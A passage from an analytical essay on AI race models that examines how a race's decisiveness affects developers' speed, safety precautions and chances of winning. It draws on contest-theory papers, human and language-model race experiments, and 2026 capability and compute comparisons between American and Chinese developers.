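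The models also differ on whether a laggard that is far behind takes risks. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead makes the laggard more willing to race against a frontrunner that pauses, because it has so little chance of winning otherwise. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, a laggard waits until it has caught up if it is not very capable or if its rivalry with the leader is only moderate. The difference is partly due to how bad it is to lose. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a smaller W makes the laggard more willing to pause.

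### Races between equal developers

Many recent models assume that all developers are equally strong. This simplifies the mathematics and may be reasonable for studying how fast they will go. But if N equal developers behave alike, each wins with probability 1/N however decisive the race is. These models have no strongest contestant to select, so they can't show whether luck would help a weaker one.

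Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of catastrophe rise.

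Firms keep racing when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. The main results concern the number of firms and each firm's resources. They don't involve a stronger and a weaker firm, so they don't show whether the race selects the strongest one.

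Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two identical firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop. Effort is how long a firm keeps going. The risk of disaster rises with the level of the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where

β + γ/2 = the rate at which disaster arrives

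where β is how fast a firm's own progress increases the value of the prize, and γ is how strongly a lead increases its share. So γ is the decisiveness of the contest, and half of it counts because level firms each have half the prize.

In one numerical example, β is 0.3 and the disaster rate starts at 0.2 and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.4 per unit of progress. If a lead has no effect on the firms' shares (γ = 0), both stop after 1.0 units, by which time the chance of a disaster is 22%. Raising decisiveness to γ = 1 lets them go as far as 3.5 units, with a 78% chance of a disaster on the way.

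When γ is above about 1.8, the firms may stop at different times, so one of them finishes ahead. The firms were identical and either could have stopped first, so the race hasn't selected the stronger one. The result also depends on each firm seeing what the other does. If news of a stop arrives slowly enough, both firms racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI models that firms use internally before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

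Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is unusual in varying decisiveness directly and reporting the result. In the model, three identical labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A logistic formula with decisiveness κ converts the labs' arrival dates into their chances of winning a commercial prize.

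| Decisiveness | Computing power spent on research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe | Each lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% | One in three |
| Baseline (κ = 0.075 per month) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | One in three |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% | One in three |

A lab will accept another month of delay only if that makes the race safer by a large enough amount. Gan measures this by cumulative hazard, H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). With N labs, the smallest reduction in H that makes a lab accept the delay is

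Nd + κ(N − 1)π

where d is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term is multiplied by N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the baseline, the first term is 0.0075 and the second is 0.075, so most of the pressure to go fast comes from the contest. Halving κ cuts the total from 0.083 to 0.045.

The size of these effects depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured κ, so Gan sets it to make labs spend half their computing power on research. If the baseline chance of catastrophe is 25%, the contest explains less of the gap between racing and a common limit on research.

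Under Gan's formula, a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins the prize 55% of the time in the baseline. Halving κ, which makes the race less decisive, lowers this to 44%. These figures assume the head start stays the same. In a less decisive race, the frontrunner might slow down more than its rivals and lose part of its lead, or the rivals might slow down more and let the lead grow. A model with identical labs can't show which would happen.

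| Model | Effort | Strength | Decisiveness | Does the strongest win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety given up | Capability, from 0 to µ | Complete | Always |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety given up | Capability, from 0 to µ | m | More often as m rises in the example above |
| Roussel and colleagues | Racing instead of pausing | Lead in capability, Δ | 1/σ | Depends on σ and on who races |
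| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources spent on speed | No comparison of stronger and weaker firms | Effect of speed on the chance of being first | No answer |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Progress before stopping | Equal | γ | No strongest firm |
| Gan | Computing power spent on research | Equal | κ | No strongest lab |

Only two models, one by Emery-Xu and colleagues and the other by Roussel and colleagues, let contestants differ in strength and let the amount of luck vary. In both, two contestants each make one choice. Neither model lets a laggard copy the frontrunner's work or a frontrunner use its AI to speed up its own research, although copying or faster research could change the size of the lead during the race.

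### Why more effort isn't simply better

Effort in an AI race is harder to judge than work in a promotion contest, which is plainly useful, or lobbying, which is plainly wasteful. It may lead to better medicine and faster economic growth, but it also adds a risk that falls partly on people outside the race. A fall in total effort, like the one past the peak in the drug race, could therefore be a benefit in an AI race.

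Total effort is also hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of work. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm's resources go to either speed or safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms makes the race more dangerous without changing total spending. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms it may also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A designer who cut total effort to reduce risk could therefore end up cutting safety work.

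Whose effort matters depends on where the danger comes from. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions count. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the most advanced firm adds to the risk, so a trailing firm's work is harmless unless it makes the leader go further. In Gan's model, every lab's research adds to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of their model in which the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. The more the loser's precautions count, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each state can rely on the other's precautions instead of its own.

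Slowing down can also increase the risk. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. Delay gives researchers more time to learn how to make later models safe, but it also prolongs exposure to existing models. In Gan's baseline, the learning has the larger effect, so slowing down reduces the risk. If safety knowledge didn't improve with time, slowing down would increase the risk, and the labs would have no reason to hold back even if they could all agree to.

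If the labs in Gan's model chose jointly, they would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, and the race would last 69 months instead of 18. Gan doesn't present this as the best outcome for society. The calculation leaves out customers' gains from better AI, which might justify a faster race, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone other than the labs, which might justify an even slower one.

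## Which developers would reach the frontier first if decisiveness fell

Making an AI race less decisive could change who reaches the frontier first, as well as how fast and how carefully everyone works. The argument has three steps:

1. In a less decisive race, strong developers win less often and weak ones more often.
2. Strong and weak developers differ in something that matters, such as caution, resources or country.
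3. A less decisive race would therefore tend to have a different kind of winner.

The first step holds in most models, though the shift can be small. The second clearly holds for country and computing power, but is much less certain for caution, the trait that matters most for safety.

### How far the chances move

The size of the shift depends on how much more useful work one developer gets done than the other. Suppose r falls from 1.38 to 0.5 in Tullock's formula and two developers keep working as hard as before. If the stronger one gets 10% more done than its rival, its chance of winning falls only from 53% to 51%. If it gets twice as much done, its chance falls from 72% to 59%, and if it gets ten times as much done, its chance falls from 96% to 76%.

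Lower decisiveness sometimes doesn't change each developer's chance of winning. In the two-firm drug race, the stronger firm has the same chance of winning at every r above 2 once both firms adjust their budgets, so an extremely decisive race would have to become much less decisive before the weaker firm gained anything. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, extra luck can also lead the laggard to stop racing, and the frontrunner then regains some or all of the chance it had lost to luck.

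### When a cautious developer benefits

Suppose that one of the two developers, the cautious one, takes precautions its rival skips, and that the stronger developer's chance of winning falls from 72% to 59%.

| Which developer is cautious | Cautious developer's chance before | Cautious developer's chance after |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger one | 72% | 59% |
| The weaker one | 28% | 41% |
| Either, with equal probability | 50% | 50% |

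If p is the stronger developer's chance of winning and q is the probability that it is the cautious one, the cautious developer wins with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

Lower decisiveness therefore makes a cautious winner less likely only when q is above one half. Even then, the effect is small unless strength and caution are closely linked. For example, if q is 0.7, the cautious developer's chance of winning falls from 59% to 54%. If both developers are cautious, or neither is, which one wins makes no difference to safety.

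These figures leave out the time and money that precautions usually take. Suppose the stronger developer still has twice its rival's budget, and the cautious one spends a quarter of its own budget on safety work that doesn't make it faster.

| Which developer is cautious | Its chance at r = 1.38 | Its chance at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger one | 63.6% | 55.1% |
| The weaker one | 20.5% | 38.0% |
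| Either, with equal probability | 42.1% | 46.5% |

Now lower decisiveness helps the cautious developer even when caution is unrelated to strength. A decisive race rewards speed, including speed gained by skipping precautions, and more luck makes speed matter less. With these numbers, the cautious developer loses from lower decisiveness only if it is the stronger one more than about two-thirds of the time. If precautions took more than half its budget, it would gain in every case, because it would be slower than its careless rival even when it was the stronger developer.

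### Caution that depends on position

The discussion so far has assumed that each developer's caution is fixed, but a developer might be careful when it is ahead and careless when it is behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, for example, the frontrunner can pause while the laggard races. This happens if the frontrunner's lead is 0.4, the uncertainty, σ, is 0.2, the winner takes everything, and both states think that losing control of their AI would be as bad as a safe win would be good. If σ doubles to 0.4, the laggard pauses too. The frontrunner's chance of winning then falls from 78% to 73%, so the laggard wins more often, but the winner has taken full precautions every time instead of 78% of the time.

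Real developers may not respond this way. The model gives each state only two choices and assumes that both states calculate the risks correctly. Two experiments from 2026 tested how people and language models behave in a simplified AI race.

### People in an idealised race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a new technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

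The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

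The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. They had also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to affect how often participants chose Unsafe, but found no sign of it.

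People also tended to copy their rivals, which was the clearest of the other patterns in the data. The odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the other player had just chosen Unsafe. This could make carelessness spread from one developer to another, whichever of them is stronger.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe in a round, each additional step of a player's lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After both chose Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations finds no clear effect of being ahead or behind.

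In the experiment, both companies start level and can go faster only by choosing Unsafe, so a company that is ahead must have chosen Unsafe more often. A real developer may be ahead because it has better researchers or more computing power, and the experiment can't show whether that kind of lead makes a developer more careful.

The race illustrates how a decisive rule can favor carelessness. Over nine rounds, a company that always chooses Safe takes 9 steps, while a rival that chooses Unsafe just once takes 9.5 and wins for certain. If each company's chance of winning were instead its share of the total steps, the safe company would win 49% of the time against that rival and 40% of the time against one that always chose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han used the same winning rule in every group, so nobody knows whether the players would have taken fewer risks under a less decisive one.

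Setbacks in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm rivals and the public. Managers, investors and regulators also influence a firm's decisions, and they may restrain a reckless executive or push a careful one to hurry.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-company game and compared them with the human players. The table shows how often some of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

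| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Most of the models were more extreme than the average person, and each was more predictable than people as a group. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Humans played all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three, and nearly all of the two Claude models' games fell into two. A simulated race between copies of one model could therefore miss most of the variety among human decision-makers.

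Being behind had no consistent effect either. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. But when the prompt gave its company a highly risk-tolerant executive, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. GPT-5.4-nano, without that executive in the prompt, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position in the race.

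Some of this behaviour may come from confusion, since a model can give sensible-looking answers without following the race. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The seven models in the comparison didn't include this one and may have understood the game better.

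The results describe how models responded to particular prompts, so Gemini's high rate of Unsafe choices isn't evidence that Google takes more risks than Anthropic. The rates would matter more if developers let such models decide how fast to proceed.

### Who is ahead now

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows scores for some of the models that leading developers released in the first half of 2026, with Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights.

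| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Range | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | No |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 | No |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 | No |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 | No |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 | No |
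| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 | Yes |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic were still in front in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 topped the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra came second on a separate index by Artificial Analysis (2026). But a high score doesn't mean a developer has reached the finish line. Hong tested six models, including the top two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

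The leaders appear to be only months ahead of open-weight developers. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, scored slightly lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released seven months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed first among all models for about a year after March 2023, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Today's strongest developer may therefore not be the strongest when AI reaches the level that decides the race. These comparisons leave out unreleased models.

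The gap in computing power is much wider. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its buildings could use, and sales records to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

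That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it.

Comparing single sites can't measure a whole country's computing power, but the gap in chip production is also large. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

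Computing power is a poor guide to the strength ratio, though, because developers can be much closer in capability than in computing power. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek's model took only about a seventh as much computing power to train. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, however, and DeepSeek's model came out eight months later, so it may have benefited from progress in between.

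### Would the winner be a different kind of developer?

If two strong developers are close together at the top, lower decisiveness would have little effect on which of them wins. It would mostly shift some of both leaders' chances of winning to developers further back. Suppose two leaders each do twice as much useful work as a third developer. If r falls from 1.38 to 0.5 and nobody changes their effort, each leader's chance falls from 42% to 37%, and the third developer's rises from 16% to 26%.

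The developers further back are more often Chinese and more often release open weights. A less decisive race would therefore probably raise the chance of a Chinese winner, and of a winner that releases its model's weights, which it cannot take back once others have downloaded them. The pattern has exceptions, since Google and Meta were also behind the leaders in the table, and OpenAI and Google have both released smaller open-weight models. A developer that releases open weights while behind might also stop if it took the lead.

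It is harder to say whether a less decisive race would have a more or less cautious winner. Strong developers may be more cautious because they can give up part of a lead to work on safety and still be ahead. They can also afford larger safety teams. But a developer may have become strong by skipping precautions, and its investors may expect it to stay in front. Capability scores and satellite images don't measure how much speed a developer gives up to be safe, so they can't settle this. Better evidence would be how developers act when a precaution would delay a release and a rival is close behind.

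### Making the race less decisive without making it closer

Helping weaker developers catch up also raises their chances of finishing first. In the drug race, however, making the rivals more equal increased the reward for extra effort, while a large cut in decisiveness (r) reduced that reward. Extra effort in an AI race can mean cutting corners, so anyone who wants a calmer race has reason to be wary of policies that only bring the rivals closer together.

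Giving lagging developers access to more computing power is one way to level the contest. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It calculates that three million of them in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. It says this would help Chinese labs close the gap with the best American models. Publishing research can have a similar effect if laggards learn more from it than leaders do.

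Sharing the benefits of AI, by contrast, makes winning less valuable relative to losing. In the two-firm Tullock contest, cutting both firms' prizes by the same proportion reduces total effort by that proportion but leaves their chances of winning unchanged. If such sharing were credible, it could slow the race without favouring weaker developers.

People who trust the current leaders more than the developers behind them have a reason to keep the race decisive. So does a government that wants its own country's developers to win, if they are already the strongest. But making the race less decisive may affect safety more by changing how developers behave than by changing who wins. Suppose the stronger developer would cause a disaster 5% of the time if it won, and its weaker rival 20% of the time. Reducing the stronger developer's chance of winning from 72% to 59% raises the overall risk from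 9.2% to 11.2%. But if the weaker developer felt less pressure to hurry and cut its risk from 20% to 15%, the overall risk would fall to 9.1%, about where it started.
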